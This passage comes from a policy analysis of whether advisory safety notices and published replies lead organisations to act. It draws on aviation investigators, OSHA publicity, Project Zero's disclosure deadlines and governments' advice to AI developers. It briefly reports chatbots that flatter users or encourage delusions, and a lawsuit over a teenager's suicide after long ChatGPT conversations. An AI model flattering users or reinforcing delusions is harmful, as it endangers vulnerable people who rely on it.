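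On 26 February 2026, more than a year after the accident, the NTSB was still trying to get ADS-B In required. It told the leaders of two House committees that it could not support the ALERT Act, one of the rival bills on the subject, because the bill as introduced left out that requirement and fell short on many other recommendations. The NTSB also published a side-by-side comparison of the bill and its own proposals.

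The burden of each request probably explains much of the difference. The FAA could separate helicopters from airliners around one airport by managing the airspace differently, while an equipment mandate would affect aircraft owners across the country and the armed forces. Timing matters too. The urgent recommendations arrived while the accident was still in the news, and writing a national equipment rule takes longer than closing a route. But a disaster that killed 67 people, a year-long investigation and a specific estimate of the warning time had not secured the mandate by then.

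When a regulator did not follow the board's advice, the board also asked Congress to turn it into law. An authority advising AI developers would have this option only if legislators were willing to listen, and a company might judge that they weren't.

### Does a duty to reply make organisations act?

Unlike Australia and the UK, the United States requires only some recipients of safety recommendations to reply. Federal law gives the Transportation Secretary 90 days to answer an NTSB recommendation but does not require private companies to answer. This allows a rough comparison of how often recommendations are followed with and without a duty to reply.

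| NTSB recommendations closed in 2025 | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation Department and its agencies | 27 | 6 | 82% |
| All other recipients | 86 | 6 | 93% |

The recipients with the duty to reply had a lower rate of action. The department's agencies are mostly regulators, and the NTSB often asks them to write rules for a whole industry, which is harder than changing one company's training. Because of this, and because the numbers are small, the difference isn't good evidence that the duty makes organisations less cooperative. But the numbers do show that a duty to reply doesn't guarantee a high rate of action, and that many organisations act without one.

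A fair test would compare similar organisations that received similar advice, only some of which had to reply. None of these schemes allows this comparison. The ATSB comes closest, but its recommendations and notices usually go to different kinds of recipient, and it doesn't report what happened after the notices.

A duty to reply can produce a clear public refusal without leading to any further action. In 2019 the NTSB made three recommendations to the FAA about sightseeing and similar flights that operate under looser rules than other commercial flights. It asked the FAA to define "aerial work" more narrowly, give its inspectors better guidance, and bring all air tours in powered aircraft under one set of national standards. The FAA defended its existing interpretation of "aerial work" in all three replies, using almost the same sentence each time. In 2025 the NTSB closed all three recommendations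 as unacceptable because it saw no prospect of further action.

A refusal can be more useful when it contains evidence. In December 2022 the ATSB recommended that Boeing improve the detection of fatigue cracks in a part of the 737's wing flaps. Boeing reviewed its records and replied that in each of ten similar cases, the crew had noticed slight changes in roll control and had still reached their destination. It also said the part failed less often than the FAA's certification limit allowed, and it declined to change the design or the maintenance programme. An engineer can check that argument and may well agree with it. Investigators are sometimes wrong, so following every recommendation would not be ideal. If a frontier AI developer refused a notice with test results and a failure rate, outside experts could examine and dispute that evidence.

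A recommendation can also stay open for years after a single reply. In May 2019 the ATSB recommended that the aircraft manufacturer ATR assess a risk in the controls of its ATR 72. One pilot might not feel that the other was also moving the controls, and no light or sound would warn them. A month later, ATR replied that it considered the recommendation addressed. The ATSB received no further response and closed the recommendation in November 2024. The Australian duty covers only the first reply, so it didn't require ATR to follow up.

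AI models change much faster than aircraft. A developer might truthfully reply that a safeguard works on its current model, then release a new model two months later on which the safeguard fails. The AAIB's practice of setting a date for the next update would suit AI developers better than a single deadline.

Following up seems to matter as much as getting a first reply. In 2025 the NTSB's recommendations staff analysed 132 responses, made 138 follow-up calls and emails, and held about 60 meetings with recipients. New managers can also reconsider a recommendation that has stayed open. In 2022 an aircraft operated by Eastern Air Link, a small Australian airline, ran off the runway at Lord Howe Island in poor visibility. The ATSB recommended better guidance on choosing an approach in marginal weather. After the airline appointed new heads of flight operations and training, it re-examined the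 accident and clarified its instructions to pilots. The ATSB recorded the changes in June 2024.

The best argument for a duty to reply is therefore that an investigator learns which organisations have refused its advice and why, and so knows where to keep pressing. There isn't good evidence here that the duty itself leads many organisations to act.

### What happens to advice that needs no reply?

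The ATSB doesn't report whether anyone follows its safety advisory notices, so outsiders can't calculate how often they are followed, though the bureau may know more than it publishes. Its annual report gives the recipient's final action for each recommendation that closed in 2024–25, but for each notice it gives the text, intended audience, release date and any related safety issue. Older notices in the ATSB's public register are marked "Closed", with no reply or action shown in the list.

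Part of the explanation is that the ATSB would struggle to find everyone to whom some notices are addressed, let alone ask what they had done. In 2024–25, one notice went to every owner and maintainer of the DHC-1 Chipmunk, an old training aircraft, and another to any organisation capable of research on how to wear a lifejacket with a multipoint seatbelt. Only three of the seven notices were linked to a formal safety issue, on which the ATSB could record progress instead.

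The Cessna 206, whose extended flaps block the rear emergency exit, shows how the two records differ. In July 2021 the ATSB recommended that its manufacturer, Textron Aviation, make sure pilots knew about the danger. More than three years later, in November 2024, Textron issued a bulletin it called mandatory, calling for a warning placard in the pilot's view. The ATSB published the date, the wording of the placard and the deadline for fitting it. The annual report doesn't give the number of owners who acted on the June 2025 notice about the same exit, but the report came out only four months after the notice.

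Aircraft manufacturers also issue voluntary advice, and one case suggests that uptake can be poor. Airbus knew of a design limitation in the A330's cabin pressure control system and offered airlines a recommended but optional upgrade through a service bulletin. An A330 later lost cabin pressure south-west of Adelaide in February 2021, and the ATSB found that the bulletin had had "very limited uptake" across the world's A330 and A340 fleets.

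In March 2023 the ATSB recommended that Airbus address this. Airbus replied with stronger measures. It told crews that, until their airline installed the upgrade, they should follow the emergency procedure for excessive cabin altitude even when another cockpit display didn't confirm the warning. It also proposed training sessions for the affected airlines, began offering commercial incentives to install the upgrade, and started monitoring how many aircraft had it.

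This is only one case, and the ATSB doesn't give the percentage of aircraft that had the upgrade before or after. But Airbus could improve a weak response because someone had measured it. The ATSB's *Corporate Plan 2025–26* (2025) says the bureau relies on its reputation, its contact with industry and the communication of its findings. It is hard to know whether those methods work without a record of what people do after a notice.

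Measuring uptake should be much easier with frontier AI developers than with the scattered owners of light aircraft. Even without a legal duty to reply, an authority could ask every developer that received a notice what it had done, and record refusals to answer separately from refusals to act.

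## What does publishing the notice and the reply add?

Research on workplace safety and software security suggests that companies do more about a hazard when someone publishes a warning about it, or threatens to. It is much less certain whether publishing the company's reply adds anything, because the evidence is mostly individual cases.

A researcher could separate the effect of publishing the notice from the effect of publishing the reply by giving similar companies the same warning in one of three ways: privately, publicly, or publicly with a promise to publish any reply. The strongest studies compare only private and public warnings.

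### Publicity about broken safety rules

The best causal evidence comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces and fines employers that break safety rules. In 2009 its national office told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. One release that year described missing guardrails and unsuitable wiring at a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, and the local newspaper ran the story the same day.

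As the economist Matthew Johnson explained in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the cutoff created something close to a random experiment. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but is far more likely to be in the newspaper. OSHA told nobody outside the agency about the cutoff, so employers had no reason to aim for a penalty just below it. Johnson looked at what inspectors later found at other workplaces near these employers. Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* gives the main calculation:

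- Workplaces in the same sector and within 5 km of an employer just above the cutoff had 0.45 fewer violations at later inspections than those near an employer just below it.
- OSHA didn't apply the cutoff strictly, so crossing it raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points.
- Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations for each press release that OSHA actually issued.
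- Workplaces near employers just below the cutoff averaged 2.36 violations, so a press release reduced violations by about 73%.

This is more than an inspection usually achieves. An inspection typically leads to 48% fewer violations when inspectors return to the same workplace, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the published study. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release.

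The 210 figure is less certain than the 73% because it depends on how far the effect spreads. The 2017 draft counted only workplaces within 5 km and got a minimum of 40 inspections. In Johnson's 2022 slides on *Regulation by Shaming*, the effect extends to 50 km, which includes many more workplaces.

Serious accidents also became less common. OSHA inspects a workplace after a death or an accident that hospitalizes three or more workers. Over three years, groups of workplaces near an employer above the cutoff had 0.13 fewer of these inspections on average, a drop of 47%. Johnson found no effect on violations in other sectors, and none when he repeated the analysis with made-up cutoffs, so coincidence seems unlikely.

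However, these results don't transfer directly to safety advisory notices. OSHA's press releases announced that an employer had broken the law and faced a large fine, and only about 1% of inspections led to penalties above the cutoff. A safety advisory notice doesn't accuse anyone of breaking a rule, so a company has less to fear from appearing in one. Nearby employers could also check themselves against legal standards, and OSHA could fine them if they fell short. Johnson compared fined employers that got publicity with fined employers that didn't, so he measured what publicity adds to enforcement, which may be more than it achieves alone.

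Some of the effect could have come from fear of fines, since a manager who read about a neighbour's penalty might have expected an inspector next. Johnson doubts that this was the main reason. If managers had treated the releases as a guide to OSHA's priorities, they would have concentrated on the violations described in them, but they improved at least as much on other rules. The employers named in the releases also seemed to improve more than employers that received almost the same fine but no publicity, though Johnson calls this result only suggestive because the sample was small.

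Johnson's preferred explanation is that employers feared how their workers would react. Compliance improved in areas where unions were strong but not where they were weak. Customers can react too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson taught, gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA issued a press release about the manufacturer. So publicity seems to work when its readers can penalise a company for poor safety. Few AI researchers belong to unions, but rival companies compete to hire them, which may give them similar leverage.

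The most useful finding for AI may be that press releases changed the behaviour of companies they didn't mention. A notice about one developer's model could prompt other developers to check their own, and they would be unlikely to miss the notice in such a small industry.

An authority could weaken this effect by publishing too much. OSHA issued press releases mostly for the worst cases, and Johnson found larger effects in areas with strong local newspapers. If an authority issued a notice about every minor fault in AI models, journalists would probably stop reporting the notices, and developers' staff and customers might stop reading them. Johnson's main results compare one press release with none, so they can't show how many would be too many.

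### The threat of publication in software security

Software security offers the closest working model for AI notices, because the people who find a flaw usually can't order anyone to fix it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software made by Google and other companies, follows the coordinated disclosure process below, as Project Zero (2019) explains in a policy page that it has since updated:

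1. The team privately sends the software maker a detailed description of the flaw and sets a 90-day deadline.
2. Within a week, it announces that it has reported a flaw and gives the deadline, but not the technical details. It added this step as a trial in 2025.
3. If the software maker releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, which gives users time to install the fix.
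4. If the software maker commits to a fix shortly after the deadline, the team may allow up to 14 extra days.
5. If no fix is coming in that time, the team publishes the details at the deadline.

The deadline is only seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. The 2025 trial is meant partly for companies that build products on someone else's software and must pass the fix on to their own users. Many businesses build on frontier AI models in the same way, and they would learn from an early announcement that a fix might be coming.

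Before Project Zero, Google's researchers had spent more than a decade letting software makers decide when to publish. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. With deadlines, software makers have fixed about 85% of flaws within 90 days, according to counts by Google (2015), Schoen (2022) and Project Zero:

| Period | Flaws counted | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed in the 14-day extension | Fixed later, or published without a fix |
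|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to February 2015 | 154 | 85% | No extension available | 15% |
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 1,629 (85%) | 238 (12%) | 60 (3%) |
| 2019 to 2021 only | 346 | 294 (85%) | 34 (10%) | 18 (5%) |

These figures slightly overstate software makers' performance because they leave out flaws the makers refused to fix. Of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021, software makers refused to fix 14 and had not yet fixed another 11 when Schoen counted them. They fixed about 78% of all 376 within 90 days.

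That is still a high rate for requests with no legal force. The percentage has held steady over ten years, which suggests that software makers haven't grown tired of the deadlines, although a software engineer who receives a report reads more attentively than the general public. The deadline seems to affect when companies finish, since far more fixes arrived during the two-week extension than after it. The average time to fix a flaw also fell from about 80 days to 52 in the three years to 2021. Schoen cautions that the samples are small and that the figures can change depending on which software the team examines.

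A company's ordinary release schedule also affects how quickly it fixes flaws. From 2019 to 2021, Google fixed 53 of 56 flaws within 90 days and Microsoft fixed 61 of 80. Schoen suspects that Microsoft's monthly schedule for security updates made the deadline harder to meet. An AI developer can change a filter between model releases, but it might need to wait for the next model to correct a deeper fault.

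Project Zero's counts don't show how many of these flaws companies would have fixed as quickly without a deadline. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues studied this question more directly in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), using records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American organisation that passes reports of flaws to software makers. They found that disclosure made software makers 137% more likely to release a fix, and that immediate disclosure brought the fix forward by almost 29 days. A later version appeared in a journal as *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010).

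The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the researchers' raw data from 2001 to 2003 on how long flaws remained unfixed, and the curves seemed to contradict the popular belief that publicity speeds up fixes. But Arora and colleagues also found that software makers fix severe flaws faster, so if people tend to report severe flaws privately, a simple comparison will make private reports look more effective than they are. The data are also more than twenty years old, and companies have since become much more used to handling such reports.

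Who sends a warning may matter, as well as whether it is published. Software makers responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, and Arora and colleagues thought this might be because of CERT/CC's close contact with software makers and the value of its analysis. A government institute that already tests a developer's models might have a similar advantage over an authority that the developer's engineers have never dealt with.

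Unlike most AI notices, a published report on an unfixed software flaw gives attackers technical details, so the software maker may hurry to fix the flaw to protect its users as well as its reputation. Project Zero argues that attackers gain little from its reports, because turning one into a reliable attack takes a lot more work. If so, reputation probably explains more of the hurry. Even then, a notice that described a weakness in an AI model without explaining how to exploit it would put less pressure on the developer than a full technical report, and the authority would have good reason to leave out the explanation if the weakness were dangerous.

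Deadlines can also shift effort from one problem to another. Project Zero understands that some software makers have prioritised its reports over reports from people who set no deadline. Schoen warns that Project Zero's reports may get faster action than others because of the risk of disclosure and the team's reputation. An AI developer might likewise fix a minor problem that the public knows about before a serious one that only its staff have found. An authority that published many notices about minor problems could make this worse.

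### Publishing a refusal

The studies of press releases and software flaws measured what happened after someone published a warning or threatened to publish one. They provide little evidence on whether a company behaves differently because the public will see its reply.

When a software maker declines to fix a flaw that Project Zero has reported, the team marks it "WontFix" and publishes the technical details with its own assessment of the company's response. The team says software makers now examine its reports much more carefully as a result. This is its own impression, and it gives no figures, but the effect is plausible because an engineer who expects other experts to read a refusal has more reason to check it first.

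A dispute between the ATSB and a small charity shows in more detail what publishing a refusal can achieve. Angel Flight Australia arranges for volunteer pilots to fly people from rural areas to medical appointments. In June 2017 one of its flights had a fatal crash near Mount Gambier in South Australia. The ATSB found that commercial flights were available for nearly two-thirds of the private flights the charity organised. In August 2019 it recommended that Angel Flight take action so that it could consider the safety benefits of using commercial flights.

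The ATSB published the exchange that followed in *Angel Flight Australia consideration of commercial flights*. Angel Flight rejected the recommendation in September and disputed the bureau's claim that the charity's passenger flights had a fatal accident rate more than seven times that of other private flights. Angel Flight argued that a fair comparison would include its flights without passengers. On that basis, the rates were 0.5 and 0.2 fatal accidents per 10,000 flights, and the difference was not statistically significant.

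On 4 November the ATSB's chief commissioner, Greg Hood, replied that these reasons did not address the evidence behind the recommendation that airlines are safer than private flights. He said the bureau would publish the charity's response but offered the charity a chance to reconsider first. Angel Flight's chief executive, Marjorie Pagani, told Australian Flying that many passengers strongly objected to travelling by airline and that the ATSB had overlooked the personal nature of the service.

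The charity's founder then retired from the board, and the new board invited Hood to visit before it gave a formal answer. By March 2020 the visit was no longer possible, and the bureau had published the correspondence. The ATSB's record of a related safety issue (2019) shows that the bureau then asked the charity to explain its reasons more clearly for the public record and said it would publish the explanation.

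Angel Flight's reply in May 2020 was much more informative than its first refusal. The board readily accepted that airlines had a better safety record than private flights. But it said airline timetables often didn't match medical appointments, so passengers would need to stay overnight. It also expected to lose volunteers and donations if it made airlines the first choice. It would keep using airlines as a backup, as it already did for about 20% of passenger transfers. The ATSB closed the issue as "Not addressed" because airlines remained substantially safer and the risk still existed.

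Angel Flight gave a better explanation but kept its policy. The explanation could still help patients and doctors, who could now read that the charity agreed airlines were safer and why it used volunteers. A business customer could use an AI developer's refusal in the same way, perhaps by adding its own safeguard or choosing another model. Publication alone doesn't explain the improved reply, since the board had also changed and the ATSB had kept asking.

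Angel Flight was more willing to make changes that didn't affect its basic model. The ATSB had also found that the charity gave its pilots too little guidance. Angel Flight introduced an online course, required new pilots to complete at least two mentoring flights, and adopted a safety management system. The ATSB had also expected it to stop calling its flights "missions," but it refused. The ATSB closed the guidance issue as adequately addressed, though it thought some of the measures fell short of best practice. The charity had started work on the measures before the report came out, so the published finding can't have prompted all of them.

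The published recommendation also did not lead to the binding rules for these flights, which took effect in March 2019, five months before the ATSB's report. CASA's *Explanatory Statement* (2019) set out the rules' conditions on pilots' experience and medical fitness and on aircraft maintenance. The charity Angel Flight challenged the rules in the Federal Court of Australia and lost, as Australian Flying reported (*Angel Flight Australia v Civil Aviation Safety Authority*, 2021).

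The dispute also put the ATSB under scrutiny. Angel Flight attacked the report in a public statement, and the ATSB replied with its own. A Senate committee then examined the bureau's work in the Parliament of Australia's *Performance of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau* (2019). According to Australian Flying, the committee didn't recommend withdrawing the ATSB's report. A large AI developer could afford a much longer public argument than a charity could, so an authority would need to be confident in its evidence before publishing a notice.

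### Empty replies and lost candour

A company can satisfy a demand for a public answer without saying much. In its first message, Angel Flight said only that its board would consider the matter. An AI developer could send the same polished reply to every notice, which might reassure readers who don't know the subject. An authority that published such replies without comment could even improve the reputation of a company that had done nothing.

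The ATSB published Hood's letter beside Angel Flight's refusal, so readers could see which argument the charity had failed to answer. Project Zero's assessments of refusals and the British air accident investigators' grades serve the same purpose. But writing a good assessment takes expertise, and an authority may struggle to judge a developer's claims about a model it can't examine closely.

A harder problem is that publication may make companies less candid with investigators, who rely on them to volunteer information. Angel Flight was frank about its fear of losing donations even though the ATSB had said it would publish the reply. But a charity with a sympathetic cause has less to lose from frankness than an AI developer that faces lawsuits and wants to keep technical details from competitors. The studies of press releases and software flaws measured violations, accidents and fixes, so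 they can't show whether companies became more guarded in private. An authority could limit the loss of candour by publishing only the formal reply and keeping its working conversations with the developer confidential.

An authority that issued enough notices could test the effect of publishing replies. It would publish every notice, choose at random which ones included a promise to publish the developer's reply, and compare how often developers fixed the problem in each group. Collecting enough cases might take years because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and developers might start treating all notices alike. But even a small trial would provide better evidence than the Angel Flight case, in which the board, the publicity and the ATSB's requests all changed within a few months.

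## What have AI developers done when public authorities gave them advice?

AI developers have often made changes after a public authority advised them to, but the advice alone rarely explains the changes. Most of the authorities could also have punished the company, and some of the companies had started making changes before the advice arrived. The closest parallel to a safety advisory notice is a caution that Japan's privacy regulator gave OpenAI in 2023.

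### Japan's caution to OpenAI

Japan's privacy commission cautioned OpenAI under Article 147 of the country's privacy law on 1 June 2023 and published a summary the next day in its *Notice on the Use of Generative AI Services* (2023). The law firm Atsumi & Sakai described the caution as administrative guidance in *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (2023).

The commission was mainly concerned about sensitive personal information, such as medical histories, in the data OpenAI collected to train its models. It told OpenAI not to obtain such information without consent, apart from some legal exceptions, and in particular to:

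- try to keep sensitive information out of the data it collected, and reduce whatever got in as soon as possible
- delete or anonymise anything that remained before turning the data into a training set
- stop collecting sensitive information from particular websites if the commission or the person concerned asked, unless it had a legitimate reason to refuse
- leave alone any sensitive information that users typed into ChatGPT after opting out of training, again unless it had a legitimate reason
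- explain in Japanese, to users and non-users, why it was using their personal information.

The summary contains no deadline and no request for a reply. In form, the caution is very close to an Australian safety advisory notice to a single company, but its content differs because Japanese law already restricted the collection of sensitive information without consent. OpenAI could ignore the caution but still had to obey that law. The commission also said it might take further action if it learned of new concerns.

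In the same document, the commission warned businesses that they might break the law if they entered personal data into a chatbot without consent and the provider used it for anything other than producing an answer. It told them to check that the provider would not train on the data. This gave OpenAI's Japanese customers a legal reason to ask about its practices, which may have put more pressure on the company than the caution did.

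The commission did not publish a reply from OpenAI with the caution. It would be hard to credit the caution with the privacy improvements OpenAI made that year, because OpenAI had already done more to explain its use of data and give people control over it about five weeks earlier, after Italy's privacy regulator intervened. *Responses of Privacy Authorities to ChatGPT*, from Japan's Cabinet Office, reports that the regulator ordered a temporary halt to ChatGPT in Italy on 30 March 2023. The regulator met OpenAI twice in early April, set out the changes it wanted on 12 April, and lifted the halt on 28 April after OpenAI had made improvements.

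Sakamaki (2023), in *Japanese privacy commission's caution about OpenAI indicates shift toward more scrutiny*, called the guidance "only a slap on the hand", but thought it showed that a usually cautious regulator was starting to watch generative AI more closely. If OpenAI's lawyers agreed, the guidance could have influenced the company as a sign of future enforcement, even if OpenAI learned nothing from it.

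### A law built on advice

Two years later, Japan based its main AI law on guidance and cooperation. An expert panel had recommended in December 2024 that the government be able to ask Japanese and foreign companies for information and advise them when something serious went wrong. According to Jiji Press's *Japan Panel Seeks Law to Gain Cooperation from AI Developers* (2024), the panel worried that too much regulation would hold back innovation. It wanted legal restrictions only where the government couldn't expect companies to act voluntarily.

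Japan's AI Promotion Act passed on 28 May 2025 and took full effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Progress of the AI Strategy Expert Panel* (2025). Article 16 lets the government gather information, analyse cases where misuse of AI has violated people's rights, and then give companies guidance and advice. Article 7 requires companies that use AI in their business to cooperate with government policy. But the Act has no penalties, and the law firm One Asia Lawyers, in *Japan's AI Legislation* (2026), considers Article 7 the only one of the Act's 28 articles that is really addressed to companies.

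A company therefore has a general duty to cooperate, but nothing happens under the Act if it doesn't. This makes Japan a better test of how companies respond to advice alone than countries where a privacy regulator can advise a company and then fine it.

### The requests to X over Grok

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real people without their consent. Many did so on X, Musk's social media platform. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards immediately. It also sent written questions about how the company would prevent deepfakes and other images that violated people's rights, The Straits Times reported in *Musk's Grok AI faces scrutiny from Japan over sexualised images*.

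Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, made the request public on 16 January. Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) reported that X had not responded by then. Onoda said the government would consider every option, including legal measures, if the situation didn't improve. Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, reported that the next steps could include guidance under the AI law, which would also have been non-binding.

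X and xAI had made changes by the time Onoda spoke, but her announcement can't have caused them. Other governments had already taken stronger action, as the dates in Anadolu Agency's *Japan calls on X to act against Grok's obscene content* and The Star's *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) show:

| Date in January 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 | India instructed X to carry out a comprehensive review |
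| 10 | Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok |
| 11 | Malaysia temporarily restricted access to Grok |
| 14 | xAI said it had stopped users editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing |
| 16 | Japan disclosed its request and said X had not responded |

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had also urged xAI to act and was investigating whether the images violated state law. X then said that Grok would no longer generate images of undressed real people in places where this was illegal, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026). Limiting the change to those places suggests that legal risk mattered to the company.

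Japan may still have influenced X privately, because the Cabinet Office sent its request before Onoda announced it and Japan is X's biggest overseas market. But Onoda complained that people could still create such images after the changes. X had partly fixed the problem without answering the government, so people who judged it only by its lack of a reply would have missed the fix. Its announcement, though, might have led them to think the problem was solved.

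### What X wrote when it did reply

In April 2025 Japan's communications ministry published X's *Hearing Sheet on Responses to Illegal Information on Social Media* (2025), which sets out the company's answers beside the ministry's questions. It covers social media rather than AI, but few published replies come from a company so close to a frontier AI developer.

The ministry had asked platforms to deal with posts that recruit people for crimes by advertising the crimes as part-time jobs. When it asked how widely these posts circulated on X, the company replied that it had no specific data. Its reply about removing them was that it was working with the National Police Agency to respond faster. The ministry also wanted stricter identity checks when people open accounts, and X described an optional check available only to individuals who paid for its premium service.

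These answers are polite and mostly uninformative. They show that X had no figures for a problem the government considered serious, a gap that a journalist or member of parliament could ask about. But nobody could tell from them whether X was removing more of the posts than before.

In August 2026, another part of the Cabinet Office was working on a voluntary code about intellectual property and generative AI, with rules meant to discourage empty answers. The code would ask developers to disclose how they collect training data and, in some circumstances, to answer questions, as Japan Today reported in *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*. Companies would either comply or explain why they hadn't, and the government would publish a list of those that had accepted the code.

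To comply with the draft code, a company with no system for answering questions would have to say so and say when the system would be ready, according to a lawyer's summary, Watanabe's *Generative AI Intellectual Property Principle Code* (2026). The same rule would be useful for safety notices, because a developer that said it was still investigating would have to give a date, and readers could see whether the developer met it.

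### Japan decides that advice isn't enough

By November 2026, Japan was planning to add orders and penalties to its AI law, which had taken full effect just over a year earlier. A government working group had begun reviewing the law in late October because of growing concern that people might misuse powerful AI or that it might behave unexpectedly and endanger lives. According to the official summary of the group's first meeting, described in Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Act Review Considers Safety Duties and Penalty-Backed Orders* (2026), members thought the voluntary system for gathering information worked in some cases but not in others, and that the law might now need to require some disclosures.

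One member said that Article 16 was written for cases where somebody's rights have already been violated. The government might struggle to use it to ask about a dangerous capability that hadn't yet hurt anyone, which is when a safety notice would be most valuable. Another member said that Japan's industry-specific laws mostly covered the use of AI, so nothing governed the development and testing of models.

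Infobae's *Japan Prepares Fines for AI Companies, Including Foreign Ones* (2026) gives stronger, though second-hand, evidence that advice had failed. It cites the website Startup Fortune, which reported that companies can currently choose whether to answer the government's inquiries and that, according to the draft reform, some didn't cooperate. Infobae's article doesn't name or count them, so it is unclear whether X was one of them or how often other companies cooperated.

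Under the draft, the government would still begin by recommending a correction. If the company ignored the recommendation without a valid reason, the government could order it to act. It could penalise the company only for disobeying the order or refusing a request for reports. This is close to the gradual escalation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. It would also give companies an incentive to reply, since staying silent would make it harder to show that they had a valid reason for refusing.

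The threatened fine may be too small to change expensive decisions. The newspaper Nikkei reported that fines could reach 100 million yen, or about $627,000, though the official draft gives no figure. That is more than the $400,000 filter repair in the earlier invented example, but only about half a percent of the $120 million cost of delaying a model. An order would matter more than the fine if disobeying it damaged the developer's reputation or led the government to restrict the model.

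Japan also has to reach companies whose main operations are abroad. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reported that the government apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Both attended a hearing on the reform, along with Google and three Japanese companies. Some members of the working group worried that the rules would mostly burden Japanese companies if Japan couldn't enforce them overseas. Publishing advice avoids this problem because a foreign developer's customers and staff can read it anywhere.

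The government planned to hold a public consultation and introduce the bill in parliament's 2027 session. Many of its advisers seem to have concluded that voluntary cooperation should remain the general rule but is no longer enough for the most powerful models.

### South Korea's recommendations

Under South Korea's privacy law, a company that receives an "improvement recommendation" from the country's privacy commission must make a sincere effort to follow it and tell the commission what it has done. This goes further than a British or Australian duty to reply, because it requires effort as well as an answer.

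In March 2024 the commission made such recommendations to six companies that offered services based on large language models: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Korean companies Naver and Wrtn. It advised them to tell users clearly that human reviewers might read their conversations, and to do more to remove identity numbers and similar details from their training data. The companies had reason to take the recommendations seriously, because the commission had fined OpenAI in 2023 for failing to report a data leak on time. The fine was only 3.6 million won (a few thousand dollars), but it showed that the commission was willing to act against a foreign developer.

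The Chinese developer DeepSeek quickly followed a more demanding recommendation. Its chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, and the Korean commission began asking how the company handled personal data. In mid-February DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea, as the commission had advised. The commission later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed into the chatbot, to companies abroad without proper consent. DeepSeek said it had stopped sending the typed messages in April, and the app returned to Korean app stores later that month.

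DeepSeek lost new users for more than two months, so this is a better example than most of a company accepting advice that hurt its business. But DeepSeek could reasonably have expected an order if it refused, since Italy had already blocked the app in January and several Korean ministries had barred it from their own computers. Cooperating also kept the app working for people who had already installed it.

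### Meta's pause in Europe

Ireland provides the clearest case of a large American developer delaying AI training after a regulator asked it to. In 2024 Meta planned to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead privacy regulator in the European Union, asked it to wait. Meta announced on 14 June that it would wait, and said it was disappointed.

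The pause lasted almost a year. In May 2025 the Irish commission said that Meta had responded to its recommendations by giving people clearer information and more notice, making it easier to object to the use of their posts, and adding measures to filter personal data. The commission also asked for a report on how well the measures were working. Meta started training on the posts later that month.

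The Irish commission's request had some effect, since it delayed Meta's plans by eleven months, but Meta was also under other pressure. The commission could have ordered Meta to stop and fined it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, and it had fined Meta €1.2 billion in a different privacy case only a year earlier. The campaign group noyb had filed complaints in eleven European countries a few days before the pause. Once it had paused, Meta also had reason to wait for a joint opinion on AI models that European privacy regulators were preparing, which they published in December 2024.

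The case suggests that a regulator may not need to use its powers if a company expects it to. But the case gives little reason to think Meta would have waited a year at the request of an institute that could only advise.

### The UK's request for safety policies

Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, though it had no power to make them do so. It also published a list of good practices in nine areas, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting them from theft.

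Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published answers before the summit. The answers varied a lot in quality. Researchers led by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at the University of Cambridge compared them with the government's list, rated Anthropic's highest, and found gaps in all of them. This comparison would have been difficult if each company had chosen its own format instead of answering the same questions.

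Publishing a policy was an easy way for a company to look responsible just before its leaders met heads of government. Some of the content also wasn't new. Anthropic had released its main policy on managing dangerous capabilities in September, more than a month before the government published the companies' answers. So the request may have done more to collect existing practices than to create new ones.

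The 2023 answers are now mostly of historical interest. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Google DeepMind published one that month, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft followed in early 2025. The British request probably helped make such documents normal, but companies can rewrite a voluntary policy at any time.

### Letters from American attorneys general

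State attorneys general in the United States often write to companies before deciding whether to sue them. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned a group of AI companies that they would hold the companies responsible for knowingly harming children. In December a similar group wrote to thirteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. It asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to independent audits and other safeguards.

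The letters contained no orders, but they differed from neutral safety advice because an attorney general can investigate a company and sue it under state consumer protection law.

OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT within days of the August letter and introduced them in September. But the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company the day after the letter. Their lawsuit was heavily publicized and concerned the same danger. OpenAI had probably also been working on the controls for some time, so the letter may at most have affected when the company announced them.

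### Which of these authorities could only advise?

The table sorts the main cases by whether the authority could have forced the company to act.

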